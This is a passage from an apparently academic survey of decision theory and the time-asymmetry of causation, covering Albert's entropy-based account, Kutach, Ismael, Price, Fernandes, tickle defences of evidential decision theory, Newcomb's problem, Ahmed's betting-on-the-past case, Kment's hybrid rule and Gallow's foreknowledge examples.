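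Albert replies that nobody could detect such a case. Anyone who reasons from the present macrostate will think that Atlantis never existed, and so will not think they caused it.

Stradis accepts this reply but thinks a larger problem remains. Cities nearly always leave traces, but small events seem not to. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and no record survives, then by the same reasoning a person who keeps their fingers still today causes the splash. The past is full of such events, so backward causation would be happening everywhere.

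Stradis responds by denying that the records disappear. The splash makes a circular wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. None of these steps is certain, since each depends on background conditions as well as on the event before it. A well-fed frog is poor evidence of a splash, because it may have eaten a mosquito, or a swan may have startled the dragonfly, or a falling pine cone may have made the wave. But every record leaves further records, so the records become more numerous as they become less reliable. Stradis argues that together they still make the splash highly probable, and snapping one's fingers would not remove them.

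This is plausible only if the number of records grows fast enough to offset the weakening of each one, and Stradis doesn't estimate either rate. Suppose every event leaves three records, and each step halves the correlation with the original splash. The information in a weak record is roughly proportional to the square of its correlation, so it falls by a factor of four at each step. The number of records only triples, so the total evidence fades. With five records per event, the evidence need not fade. Stradis concedes that some microscopic events, such as the fall of a dust particle on Mars, may leave too few records for the argument to work.

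For a theory of choice, though, the carp's splash poses no problem, even if no records of it remain. Given everything a person could observe, that particular splash is equally improbable whether or not they snap their fingers, so it doesn't affect which act has the higher expected utility. A past event poses a problem only if its probability varies with the act.

### The piano and the fly

Frisch described a case in which the probability does vary, and Stradis retells it. A pianist is playing a piece in which a melody occurs twice, each time with a different ending. She cannot remember whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she knows she always plays the piece correctly. Suppose the ending she chooses is the only record of what she has played so far. If she plays the first ending, she has almost certainly played the melody once. If she had played the second instead, she would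 almost certainly have played the melody twice. By Albert's criteria, her choice of ending probably causes the number of times she played the melody, and this time she knows about this influence.

Albert answers that she still lacks control over the past, because she cannot profit from what she knows. Fernandes (2013), in *Time, Flies, and Why We Can't Control the Past*, responds with a case in which the agent can profit. A man sits in a room with a fly. A camera records where the fly is at one moment, and a screen displays that position a moment later. A scientist watching the screen will pay the man if and only if the fly passed his face at the moment the camera recorded. The man is an expert swatter, so whether he swats as the picture appears is a reliable sign of whether the fly has just passed his face. There are no other records of where the fly was.

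Suppose the fly passed his face and he swats. If he had kept still, the fly would almost certainly not have passed, the screen would have shown something else, and he would not have been paid. On Albert's account, the swat therefore seems to cause the fly's earlier path, and the man gets money as a result.

Suppose the payment is $100, a swat costs $1 in effort, and each response is a 99% reliable sign of where the fly was. Under these counterfactuals, swatting is worth 0.99 × 100 − 1 = $98 and keeping still is worth 0.01 × 100 = $1. A CDT agent that took its causal beliefs from this account would therefore swat to get paid, which is the kind of news management that Lewis objected to in EDT.

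The weakest point in the example is the screen. By the time the man swats, the picture is already part of the present macrostate, and Albert's method changes the present only as much as removing the swat requires. If the picture stays the same, so does the fly's path, because the picture is a record of it. Fernandes argues that removing the swat also changes other things, including the picture. Some further changes are indeed unavoidable. For example, a still arm has a slightly different gravitational field from a swinging one.

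Stradis thinks that Fernandes's case needs far more changes than that. The swat can be a record of the fly only if something in the man's brain links the two, and that brain state is another record. Light that has left through the window and currents in the air would also have to be different. A world with all these changes is unlikely to be the nearest one in which he keeps still. If someone stipulates that no such records exist, Stradis uses Albert's reply to the Atlantis case, since the man could not generally know that he was in such a situation.

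The appeal to the brain state resembles the tickle defence of EDT, in which the agent conditions on the urge behind an act. But Albert's records are macroscopic, and it is not obvious that the relevant difference in the man's brain is large enough to count as a macroscopic record.

Another reply is that the swat is a good sign of the fly only while the fly prompts it. If the man starts swatting for money, his swats will stop correlating with flies. This seems right, but it concerns how he comes to act, which entropy and records alone do not explain. Fernandes also concludes that the explanation has to appeal to deliberation. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes objects more generally that a method designed to match our intuitive judgements about counterfactuals gives us no reason to evaluate them that way.

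### Influence that is real but useless

Kutach (2010), in *The Asymmetry of Influence*, accepts that people influence the past and tries to explain why they can safely ignore it. He compares this to treating a boulder as solid for every practical purpose, although it is mostly empty space. We already believe in influence that nobody could detect, such as the pull of one person's body on Jupiter, because the laws connect the two. The same laws connect present states with past ones, so Kutach sees no deep reason to deny that this connection is influence too. He holds this view even though, under some precise definitions of "influence", it commits him to saying that a photograph influenced how its subject looked.

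His main example is a man who wants a loaf of bread. If the man wants it in an hour and there is dough in the oven, he can turn the oven on to 220 degrees, which makes a loaf much more probable than leaving the oven off would. Now suppose he wants there to have been a loaf an hour ago.

He might try to make the earlier loaf more probable by bringing about something later. Kutach argues that this detour through the future achieves nothing. In ordinary physical theories, states develop continuously, so a future event is connected to the past only through the present. The direct connection between the present and the past therefore already includes anything the future event could contribute to the loaf's probability.

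The remaining possibility is that the decision influences the past directly. Traced backwards, the process runs from the decision to the weighing of options, and then to a time when the man had not thought about bread. This is not what people mean by acting to achieve a goal. He also could not learn that his decision had made the past loaf more probable, because he would have to separate its contribution from that of everything else in the present, which is his only other source of information about the past.

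A contrived comparison can also make a decision seem to influence the past. Suppose we take a past in which there was no loaf, run it forwards to now, and use the resulting state as the alternative to what the man actually decided. His decision will then seem to have influenced the loaf, and the same method works for any past event. Kutach dismisses such cases because someone has chosen the alternative for its microscopic details.

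The same objection might apply to the fly example. Kutach holds that influencing the future through the past adds nothing to influencing it directly, and the swat has no direct effect on a picture that is already on the screen. The swat seems to earn the money only if the alternative to swatting includes a different picture.

If Kutach is right, CDT's rule is good advice even though acts do not, strictly speaking, leave the past unaffected. His argument relies on people deliberating before they act. He explains this order by the same features of the early universe that explain why ferns sprout before they die, so agency is another process that runs in the direction of increasing entropy.

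### Screening off the past

*Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (Ismael 2023) applies Albert's physics to causal graphs and interventions. The mathematics of causal graphs does not favor a direction in time. Judea Pearl suggested that the direction comes from which variables we choose to treat as set from outside, and that we tend to choose earlier ones because we want to know how to act. Ismael thinks this explanation leaves out a fact about the world.

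Ismael runs the usual test for causal influence in reverse. She holds the present macrostate fixed, cuts one variable's links to *later* variables, changes its value, and checks whether the probabilities of earlier events change. Given the Past Hypothesis, they do not. The present macrostate and the low-entropy beginning already settle every past event that has left a macroscopic record, so they screen off those events from the intervention. There is no similar condition at the other end of time, so the intervention can change the probabilities of later events. Ismael describes records and effects as two sides of the same thing. Footprints, for example, are both an effect of walking on the sand and a future record of the walk.

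This gives a physical reason for the rule P(X | do(a)) = P(X) when X is a recorded past event. Her argument does not cover past events that could leave no macroscopic record, so anyone who worries about such events still needs an answer like Albert's or Kutach's.

Another worry is that the asymmetry appears only in a large-scale description of the world, and that this description reflects human senses. Ismael admits that if any grouping of microstates is allowed, some groupings will reverse the arrow. For example, one can take all the microstates that evolve from an ordinary macrostate over a hundred years, reverse every motion, and call the resulting scattered set a new "macrostate".

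She answers that no creature could live by such a description. Gathering and using information takes energy, and Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel found that in a minimal model of a causal agent, the agent's internal arrow of time always points in the direction of increasing entropy. She compares agents to the turbines in a dam, which turn with the current because people build them to exploit it. A deer that can read the signs of a recent lion hunt is more likely to survive, and those signs exist only because entropy was lower in the past. Huw Price, commenting on her work in *The Practical Arrow* (2024), insists on a sharper distinction between agents and mere spectators.

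Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, proves a related result for artificial worlds. Each world is a grid of cells that change by a deterministic, reversible rule based on the "baker's map", which stretches a square sideways, squashes it flat, cuts it up and stacks the pieces. If the initial condition is suitable and one can observe the cells only with limited precision, their changes look random, and the probabilities fit a causal graph in which every arrow points towards the future. In these worlds the large-scale description predicts exactly as well as the microscopic one, which Ebtekar says does not seem to be quite true of ours. The proof therefore shows that reversible laws can give rise to causal arrows that all point one way, but not that the causal arrows in our world arose like this.

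### Conditioning on how things start

Hardy (2026), in *Operationalism, Causality, and Quantum Theory*, gives a time-symmetric version of quantum theory in terms of laboratory operations. In the usual version, an operation has an *outcome*, which is information available afterwards. Hardy adds an *income*, which is information available before the operation but not after it. Every process then has a time-reversed counterpart with the same probability. Hardy proves that the two versions are equivalent for operations whose inputs all come before their outputs.

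In the symmetric theory, an earlier choice affects the probabilities of later results only if one conditions on the past, and a later choice affects those of earlier results only if one conditions on the future.

A lamp can illustrate this without quantum theory. Suppose it is equally likely to start on or off, and Ruth either flips the switch or leaves it alone. If her neighbour sees the lamp afterwards without knowing how it started, he learns nothing about what she did, because it is equally likely to be on in either case. If he knows that it started off, he can tell whether she flipped the switch. The same calculation works in the other direction. Among the cases in which the lamp ends off, someone who learns how it started can also tell what Ruth did. But people can make sure that the lamp is off before Ruth touches it, and they have no corresponding way to make sure that it will be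 off just after her choice, whichever she chooses.

Hardy calls this ability to fix how things start *strong preselection*. He argues that we also need it to copy information forward in time, and so to remember the past. This fits well with Albert's account, in which the Past Hypothesis fixes how the universe starts, much as turning off the lamp fixes the starting state for Ruth's neighbour.

Hardy does not claim to know why we can preselect. The physics of the early universe may not have been symmetric in time, or the existence of experimenters and their equipment may already be a heavy form of selection. He develops the second idea into a speculative proposal called "coalescence", in which the universe starts at *maximum* entropy and equipment and people occasionally form out of the disorder by chance. Anyone able to do physics would have to be in a part of the world where this had happened.

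This proposal does not need the Past Hypothesis, but it brings back the problem of the ice cube. If order can arise by chance, then a laboratory whose notebooks describe experiments that never took place may be far more probable than one with a real history. Hardy acknowledges that a few fully formed experimenters would exist in the initial state, but he does not explain why we should think our own records are any more reliable than theirs.

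## Explanations from deliberation

In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked what people mean when they call the past settled. Present events can bear on the probability of past ones, as when a wet pavement is evidence of earlier rain. So Ramsey claimed only that a person's present choice is irrelevant *for that person* to anything in the past. Other people can treat the choice as evidence of what came before it, and so can the person who made it, later on. But while people are choosing, what they do affects, for them, only the probability of future events. In a passage that Price quotes at length, Ramsey calls a person's own present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

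In symbols, Ramsey's claim is that P(X | a) = P(X) when X is past and a is an act the agent is still considering. CDT gets this result by replacing a with do(a), but Ramsey claimed it for ordinary conditional probability. If he was right, an EDT agent would also hold the past fixed, without a special rule.

Ruth's case shows why Ramsey's claim needs an argument. She is more likely to stay in bed when the air pressure is low. So for a neighbour watching her curtains, her staying in bed raises the probability of low pressure from 20% to 43%, and her getting up lowers it to 8%. Ruth knows the same statistics, yet Ramsey's claim implies that she should keep her probability at 20% while she decides.

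### The dancing chief

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, asked whether it could ever be sensible to do something now so that something else will already have happened. In his example, a tribe sends its young men to prove their bravery by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to come home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave. On the last two days the hunt is over, but he has not yet heard how it went.

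One might tell the chief that the men have either been brave, in which case he needn't dance, or not, in which case dancing won't help. Dummett answered that a fatalist could argue in the same way against taking shelter in an air raid. If the argument is bad when it concerns the future, it can't show by itself that the chief is wasting his time.

A better objection uses a test known as *bilking*, which Ask Philosopher's *Bringing about the past* (2014) explains in plain terms. One finds out whether the earlier event happened, and then does the opposite of what the supposed connection requires. Suppose a runner arrives early with news that the men were cowards, and someone dares the chief to dance anyway. If he dances, that counts against the connection. If something stops him every time, he can't dance at will, and it looks as though the hunt controls his dancing. Dummett concluded that the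 chief cannot hold all of these beliefs together:

1. His dancing is correlated with the men's earlier bravery.
2. It is up to him whether he dances.
3. He can find out whether the men were brave independently of what he intends to do.

For the dance to be reasonable, the chief has to give up the third belief. He would have to treat his intention to dance as a reason to doubt bad news about the hunt, much as someone who firmly intends to stay at home doubts a prediction that they will go out. Ramsey had distinguished the past from the future in nearly the same way, taking the past to be what people can know about without knowing their present intentions.

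Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that the idea of bringing about the past is coherent, but denies that making sense of it requires any limit on what the agent knows. Even so, Dummett's condition helps explain why such cases are rare. Most past events that people care about leave records that they can check before they act. In Newcomb's problem the opaque box prevents the agent from checking, which may be part of why one-boxing is tempting.

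### Causes as means

Price and Peter Menzies argued in 1993 that the idea of causation comes from the position of an agent. The version of their argument below adds a step about time that Price has spelled out elsewhere.

1. Two events can be correlated although neither causes the other, like a barometer reading and a storm.
2. An agent deliberating about an event treats it as having a new, independent origin in the agent's own choice.
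3. The *agent probability* of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A has such an origin.
4. A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent who wanted B. The correlation between them must therefore survive when an agent controls A.
5. Human agents deliberate before they act, so the new origin lies in A's past.
6. This origin breaks A's usual correlations with earlier events, but not its correlations with later ones. For agents like us, causes therefore come before their effects.

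Price illustrates this with doughnuts. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain kind of doughnut. Children whose parents choose to raise them in Berlin still tend to develop the craving. But if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, it is no longer evidence that the adult grew up in Berlin. So the childhood causes the craving, not the other way around. A woman's admirer might hope that she will pick the doughnut, because that would suggest she is a native Berliner. But it would make no sense for her to pick it in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up.

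Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, turn this connection with choice into a test for every theory of causation. Their Practical Relevance Constraint requires a theory to help explain why people don't act for the sake of past events. Suppose someone holds a ticket in a lottery drawn yesterday and hasn't heard the result. It seems absurd to do something now to make it more likely that the ticket won. Hume's definition makes it impossible for a present act to cause yesterday's draw. But if some present act guaranteed a win, the ticket holder would have no reason to care whether it counted as a cause.

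One-boxers challenge CDT in a similar way. No matter how a two-boxer defines "cause", a one-boxer can ask what is wrong with choosing an act for the sake of something it doesn't cause. Price and Weslake note that David Lewis, a two-boxer, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

They also doubt that the low-entropy beginning of the universe can pass their test. Suppose God announced that the universe would end, billions of years from now, in an equally low-entropy state. People would still think it made sense to plan tomorrow's dinner. By symmetry, a low-entropy beginning shouldn't make it absurd to act for the sake of yesterday. This comparison may be unfair to Albert, whose explanation depends on the records that the low-entropy beginning makes possible. Someone whose records of tomorrow's dinner were as good as our records of the past might well find it hard to deliberate about what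 to eat.

Their own explanation is that deliberation comes just before the act. Small differences in the present can be evidence of very different pasts. For example, a silver medallion found in the sand with the tiny inscription "CG 1753" would show that the long-lost Captain Greybeard ended his days on this beach. But someone who has just engraved those letters learns nothing from them about Captain Greybeard, because the engraver's own choice comes between the inscription and its supposed history. Nothing comparable comes between the inscription and what happens next.

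### Deciding for the sake of the past

Alison Fernandes, whose fly-swatting case raised a problem for Albert, builds on Price's idea but describes it in terms of evidence. *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* argues that A causes B if and only if an agent's decision on A for the sake of B in "proper deliberation" would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper if the agent's decision on A is good evidence that A will happen, and if the agent's other evidence leaves open both what the agent will decide and whether B obtains.

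Suppose that Tamsin usually takes her umbrella when it is raining, so her decision to take it is normally good evidence of rain. The definition might then seem to imply that taking the umbrella causes the rain. Fernandes argues that it doesn't:

1. Tamsin's decision is a reliable sign of rain only because she sees the weather first.
2. If she has seen it, her evidence already settles whether it is raining. Deliberating for the sake of rain would then be improper, so the definition implies nothing about causes.
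3. If she has not seen it, her decision has no connection with the weather and is not evidence of rain.

In the last case, the decision isn't evidence for anyone else either. Her housemate Tod should ignore it when deciding whether to take his own umbrella. Fernandes goes further here than Ramsey, who thought other people could still treat the decision as evidence about the past.

Tamsin's decision can still be good evidence that she will stay dry, since that connection doesn't depend on anything she observes before deciding. The difference between past and future therefore comes from deliberation coming before decision. Fernandes explains this order by memory. People cannot properly deliberate about a decision if they already know what it is, and they remember their past decisions but have nothing like memories of their future ones. Fernandes adopts Albert's explanation of why there are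 records of the past, so on her account the asymmetry is ultimately due to the low-entropy beginning of the universe.

### Noticing the urge

Tamsin can see the rain, but a gene or a parasite may influence people who don't observe it. In the general argument, Fernandes therefore assumes that any reliable link between a decision and an earlier event runs through a state of mind that is part of the agent's evidence. Ellery Eells used a closely related assumption in his "tickle" defence of EDT.

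The cat parasite shows how the defence works. In the earlier example, 10% of people carried it, petting the kitten was worth 1 and the illness was worth −10. Now suppose the parasite affects behaviour only by causing an urge to pet cats. All carriers feel the urge, and so do half of non-carriers. The kitten is petted by 90% of people who feel the urge and 10% of people who don't feel it. These figures give the same overall rates of petting as before.

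An EDT agent that feels the urge should condition on it before comparing its options. Among people with the urge, 18% carry the parasite whether or not they pet the kitten, so the urge screens off the act from the infection. Petting is then worth about −0.82 and not petting −1.82, so the agent pets the kitten, as it would under CDT. An agent that is sure it has no urge can also be sure it isn't infected, so petting is worth 1 and not petting 0, and it pets the kitten too.

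*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that Eells appealed to a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, rather than a literal tickle. Eells assumed that a common cause makes a rational agent perform an act only by giving the agent beliefs and desires according to which the act is best, and that the agent believes this. So once the agent knows its beliefs and desires, the act provides no further information about the common cause. Richard Jeffrey proposed a version that uses the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation.

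### Imperfect self-knowledge and predictors

Brian Skyrms and Lewis objected that agents may not know themselves this well. Suppose the agent judges by introspection whether it has the urge and is right only 80% of the time, while its behaviour still depends on the urge itself. It now judges that it has the urge. The table gives the values under EDT.

| | Infected, if it pets | Infected, if it doesn't | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
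|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge not noticed at all | 17% | 2% | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| Urge noticed for certain | 18% | 18% | −0.82 | −1.82 |
| Urge reported, 80% reliable | 18% | 6% | −0.78 | −0.64 |

In the last row the agent again refuses to pet the kitten, because its act is further evidence of whether it really has the urge. It would pet the kitten after such a report if its introspection were right more than about 85% of the time. EDT can therefore agree with CDT even when self-knowledge is imperfect, but only if the remaining correlation is weak enough compared with what the agent would give up.

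Ruth is worse off than this agent, because she can't feel the effect of the air pressure at all. Price and Weslake would question her statistics. They argue that a person's special knowledge of their own case can make statistics about other people irrelevant to their choice. This is a good reply when the statistics describe people who act on urges without much thought, but it is less convincing for Ruth, whose statistics describe her own mornings, including those on which she deliberated. Price and Weslake regard cases with data about agents "just like" the one choosing as highly unrealistic.

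A reliable predictor is even harder for this defence to handle. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem notices that it is inclined to take one box. If the oracle is 99% accurate even among people with exactly this inclination, the inclination doesn't screen off the choice from the prediction, and EDT still favours one-boxing by as much as before. The defence works only if the agent can observe everything about itself that the oracle used.

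Skyrms found a further difficulty even for agents that can learn everything relevant about themselves. In his model, the agent starts out undecided and repeatedly shifts its probabilities towards the act that currently looks better under EDT. As it becomes surer of what it will do, the choice carries less news about the box. Let δ be the probability of a full box given one-boxing, minus its probability given two-boxing. With the standard prizes, one-boxing looks better under EDT as long as

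1,000,000 × δ > 1,000

so δ must be above 0.001. An undecided agent with a large δ therefore moves towards one-boxing. Near certainty δ falls to 0.001, and the agent stops there, because any further movement would make two-boxing look better and push it back. If, for example, δ is 0.98 when the agent is evenly divided and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of two-boxing, it stops at p ≈ 0.00026. It is then almost sure to take one box, contrary to what Eells and Jeffrey wanted.

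Huttegger changes one of the assumptions that Skyrms shares with Eells and Jeffrey, and describes plausible ways of deliberating that avoid this result. But on his account, the two theories still conflict when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

Fernandes thinks that her account of causation needs less than a defence of EDT does. Her account concerns the evidence available to agents, so Gina, a would-be smoker, may have evidence that she carries a gene for smoking even if she hasn't noticed her desire to smoke. Fernandes admits that if these standards of evidence were too strict, all deliberation would be improper, but she thinks agents are complex enough to avoid this. On her account, a weak correlation with the past also doesn't count as backward causation, because the decision doesn't settle whether the earlier event happened. But she notes that this answer fails if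 causes need only raise the probability of their effects. One must then say that the agent's state of mind already provides as much evidence about the past as the decision does, but Ruth has no such state of mind to consult.

On Newcomb's problem, Fernandes says that her account only has to cover realistic cases. She also finds it plausible that the choice causes the earlier prediction. A CDT agent who agreed would take one box. The two theories would then agree on the choice, but for the opposite reason to the one Eells gave. Most causal theorists would say that Fernandes had changed the problem.

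### Agents and spectators

Price has used the point about deliberation to question Jenann Ismael's physical account of the asymmetry. He finds her persuasive on why people can affect the future, but thinks she hasn't explained why they can't affect the past in the same way. Physics provides evidential links between an act and earlier events as well as later ones. Something has to break the links with earlier events, and Price thinks the deliberation before the act does this.

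Price also argues that an observer doesn't become an agent just by being part of the world it observes. He borrows from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* and imagines an angel on the shoulder of each Berliner. The angels try to predict what their humans will do, but they want nothing and decide nothing. An angel's presence may unsettle its human and spoil the prediction. Price then imagines a mind related to its own body as an angel is to its human. Such a mind could learn a great deal about itself, and its predictions could interfere with its behaviour, but it would have no sense of controlling the future.

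In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) agrees that deliberation takes more than self-reference. She prefers to start with a thinner kind of agency, which even a rock has, since some of what happens is what the rock does. Deliberation develops from this when a complex system can predict the effects of its own behaviour and use them for its own ends. She objects to imagining a ready-made agent and then placing it in the world from outside. On her account, real agents deliberate in the direction of increasing entropy because they depend on it, and she calls the connection between the two directions "physical not conceptual".

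Price already accepted that the alignment is no accident. To separate the two directions, he imagines agents who intervene in a virtual world where entropy runs the other way. A player might watch broken eggs reassemble on the screen. The player's interventions would change what appears next, which is earlier according to the simulation's own entropy. Ismael isn't sure that much depends on such cases, though she comes to see the point of his emphasis. It discourages people from reading the agent's inner direction into the outside world, and it leaves room for interpretations of quantum mechanics in which influence runs both ways.

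This example supports Price's claim that the direction of an agent's influence depends on the agent as well as on the system it acts on. But the player is an ordinary person whose brain runs in the usual direction in time, so the example doesn't fully separate deliberation from physics. Ismael's physical explanation covers why agents are oriented in time as they are, which Price doesn't try to derive. The two explanations seem to fit together, and Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, presents her account as a complement to physical ones.

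### Circularity and the human point of view

Critics such as James Woodward, who defends an interventionist theory of causation, object that "bringing about" is itself a causal notion, so defining causation in terms of it is circular. Menzies and Price answered that people know what it is to bring something about from their own experience of doing it, before they have any theory of causes. Fernandes thinks the objection still applies to Price, because his agents have to assume that deliberation alone *causes* their acts. She describes deliberation in terms of what an agent is uncertain about and what its decisions are evidence for. She argues that even if evidence turned out to be a partly causal notion, people would still understand it independently, from its role in inquiry. Her reply removes the obvious circularity, but it is less clear that one can explain deciding on something "for the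 sake of" a goal without saying that the goal helped to produce the decision.

A related worry is that these theories make causation depend on people, although earthquakes had effects long before anyone could deliberate. Fernandes answers that her definition concerns what an agent's decision *would* be evidence for, so no agent has to exist. For events in the early universe, she imagines a non-physical agent whose presence disturbs nothing. If earlier states already settle an event, she breaks its evidential links with those states and keeps its links with later ones. She concedes that this "may look somewhat artificial". This method also takes the direction of time from real agents and applies it to a world without agents, so it can't explain why that world had a direction of its own.

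Price and Weslake are more willing to accept that the direction of causation depends on point of view. They compare it to the distinction between locals and foreigners, which is useful even though it reverses when people travel. They add that entropy-based theories have already given up the idea of a causal direction in the fundamental laws.

Dummett thought that a creature that never acted could still discover an asymmetry. He imagined intelligent trees that can observe the world and talk to one another but can't intervene in events. Suppose they watched a world running backwards, in which a sapling shrinks into a pip, an apple forms around the pip, and the apple rolls along the ground and leaps up to a branch. The trees would struggle to explain these events by what came before, and would do better with what came afterwards. Dummett still held that the trees would lack our full concept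 of a cause, because he thought people could acquire causal beliefs only by starting with their own voluntary actions.

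## Cases where the past seems open or the future fixed

In most decisions, it makes little difference whether an agent holds fixed the past or everything its act doesn't affect. Philosophers have looked for cases where one or both of these rules lead to a bad choice. Their examples involve determinism, reliable prophecies, entangled particles and time machines.

### Betting on the past

In *Betting on the Past*, a case from Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition P that Billy has written on a slip of paper. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 or lowers it to take Bet 2.

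| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Billy tells Suzie that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. In Ahmed's exact version, P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie is a determinist, so she believes that the past and the laws guarantee whatever she is about to do. She also believes that she chooses freely, at least in the sense that it is worth asking a decision theory for advice.

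Suzie can't affect what the world was like in 10 million BC. If p is her credence in P, CDT gives:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, and it also dominates Bet 2 in the table. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not guarantee that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Under EDT, Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she should take Bet 2. Kment, who otherwise sympathizes with CDT, also thinks she should take Bet 2. He compares Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

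CDT favours Bet 1 because it counts a prize that Suzie could win only by breaking a law of nature. Suppose she in fact takes Bet 2. On Lewis's ranking, the nearest world in which she takes Bet 1 has the same past until just before she acts, when a small miracle changes her mind. P depends only on the ancient past and the actual laws, so it is still true in that world and she wins $10. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer can find the million without a miracle, because the oracle sometimes makes mistakes.

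One response is to let the past vary and hold the laws fixed. *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, cites Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world the past depends counterfactually on the present. On this view, if Suzie had acted differently, the past would have been slightly different all the way back, and P would have had a different truth value. A version of CDT that uses these counterfactuals recommends Bet 2. But Kment constructs a matching bet about the laws, in which P is the proposition that the laws, *whatever they are*, combine with yesterday's actual state to guarantee Bet 2. If the laws stay fixed when Suzie supposes a different act, the truth value of this new P also stays fixed, and CDT favours Bet 1 again.

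The trouble also arises without a bet. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, imagines someone who cares only about speaking the truth, is confident of some deterministic theory, and has to say whether it is true. The obvious answer is yes. Causal theorists also want to say that rational agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Ahmed showed that many existing decision theories can't recommend both affirming the theory and taking both boxes. Suppose the theory is true and the person affirms it. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if they had denied it, the past would have been the same but their act different, so the theory would have been false and the denial true. CDT based on this account therefore rates denying the theory at least as highly as affirming it, however strong the evidence for the theory.

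*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes adding impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently but the past and the laws stay the same. This makes affirming the theory the right answer, but Kment points out that it does not by itself change CDT's advice to Suzie.

### Kment's hybrid rule

Kment agrees with causal theorists that agents should hold fixed the facts that their acts don't affect. He adds that they should evaluate each act assuming that those facts allow it. On this view, Suzie takes Bet 2. If the past and the laws allow her to take Bet 1, P is false and the bet loses. If they allow her to take Bet 2, P is true and the bet wins.

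The general rule combines both theories. Let D be the proposition that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does A, and let ◇A be the proposition that they allow A. Cr is the agent's credence, and EDT( ) and CDT( ) are expected utilities under the two theories:

U(A) = Cr(D | ◇A) × EDT(A | D) + Cr(not D | ◇A) × CDT(A | not D)

An agent sure that the unaffected facts determine its act therefore uses EDT, and one sure that they don't uses CDT. Anyone else takes a weighted average. The weights are credences *given that A is possible*, which can differ greatly from the agent's plain credence in determinism. In one of Kment's examples, an agent has to affirm or deny a deterministic theory L and knows the chances of three possibilities:

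- 60%: L is true, and the past guarantees that the agent will deny it.
- 10%: L is true, and the past guarantees that the agent will affirm it.
- 30%: L is false, and the laws leave the choice open.

The agent is 70% confident of L. It evaluates affirming L by setting aside the 60% possibility, which rules out that act, and L then has a probability of 10/40, or 25%. It evaluates denying L by setting aside the 10% possibility, and L is then false with a probability of 30/90, or 33%. Under Kment's rule the agent should therefore deny L. Under EDT it should affirm L, because neither answer here is evidence about whether L is true. Kment finds his result plausible on reflection, but it means that someone who cares only about the truth should deny what they think is probably true, which is uncomfortably close to the advice the rule was meant to correct.

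In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule favours taking one box if the agent is certain of determinism and two boxes if the agent is certain that its choice is open. If the agent is unsure, the size of the prizes makes the rule favour one box even at a low credence in determinism. For example, if the agent thinks the two choices equally likely and takes the oracle to be 99% accurate whether or not the past determines the choice, the rule favours one box once the agent's credence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%.

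Kment also considers an agent that becomes increasingly confident that the past *nearly* determines its choice, by fixing the chance of that choice at 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. If the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at $500,000 and $501,000. When the agent becomes certain of full determinism, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the agent's credence about the box, given that an act is possible, jumps at the same point. This explains where the jump in expected value comes from, but not why the last hundredth of a percentage point should matter so much.

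A determinist who follows the rule also has to use EDT when there is no oracle. Ruth would get up because that is evidence of fine weather, and the agent with the kitten would refuse to pet it. These are the cases that made CDT attractive, so EDT's verdicts in them are a serious drawback of getting Suzie's bet right in this way.

James Joyce defends CDT's choice of Bet 1 in a version of the case where the agent is confident of determinism but not certain. He argues that if the laws and the past leave only one act possible, the agent doesn't face a choice, so in deliberating it should consider only the possibility that its act is open. Kment answers with a bet on determinism. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning implies that even someone nearly certain of determinism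 should bet against it.

Suzie's case therefore seems to be a counterexample to standard CDT. It has little bearing on everyday decisions, because what people gain or lose hardly ever depends on whether the distant past determined what they are about to do.

### News from the future

An agent can also have reason to think that part of the future is settled. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) defines foreknowledge as information about the future that future events have caused. Its source is an "oracle", such as a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. Gallow doesn't need oracles to exist, only for an agent to take the possibility seriously.

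According to Gallow, whether an agent treats a foretold event as fixed, like an event in the past, depends on whether the agent's choice affects it. Three of his examples show the difference.

- **The ticket.** A ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The oracle says that the coin will land tails.
- **The two coins.** The agent must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If it flips the black coin, it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Nothing is at stake if it flips the white one. The oracle says that the coin the agent flips will land tails.
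- **The armour.** A pauper going into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost his life's savings. He values his life ten times as much as the savings. The oracle says that he will survive.

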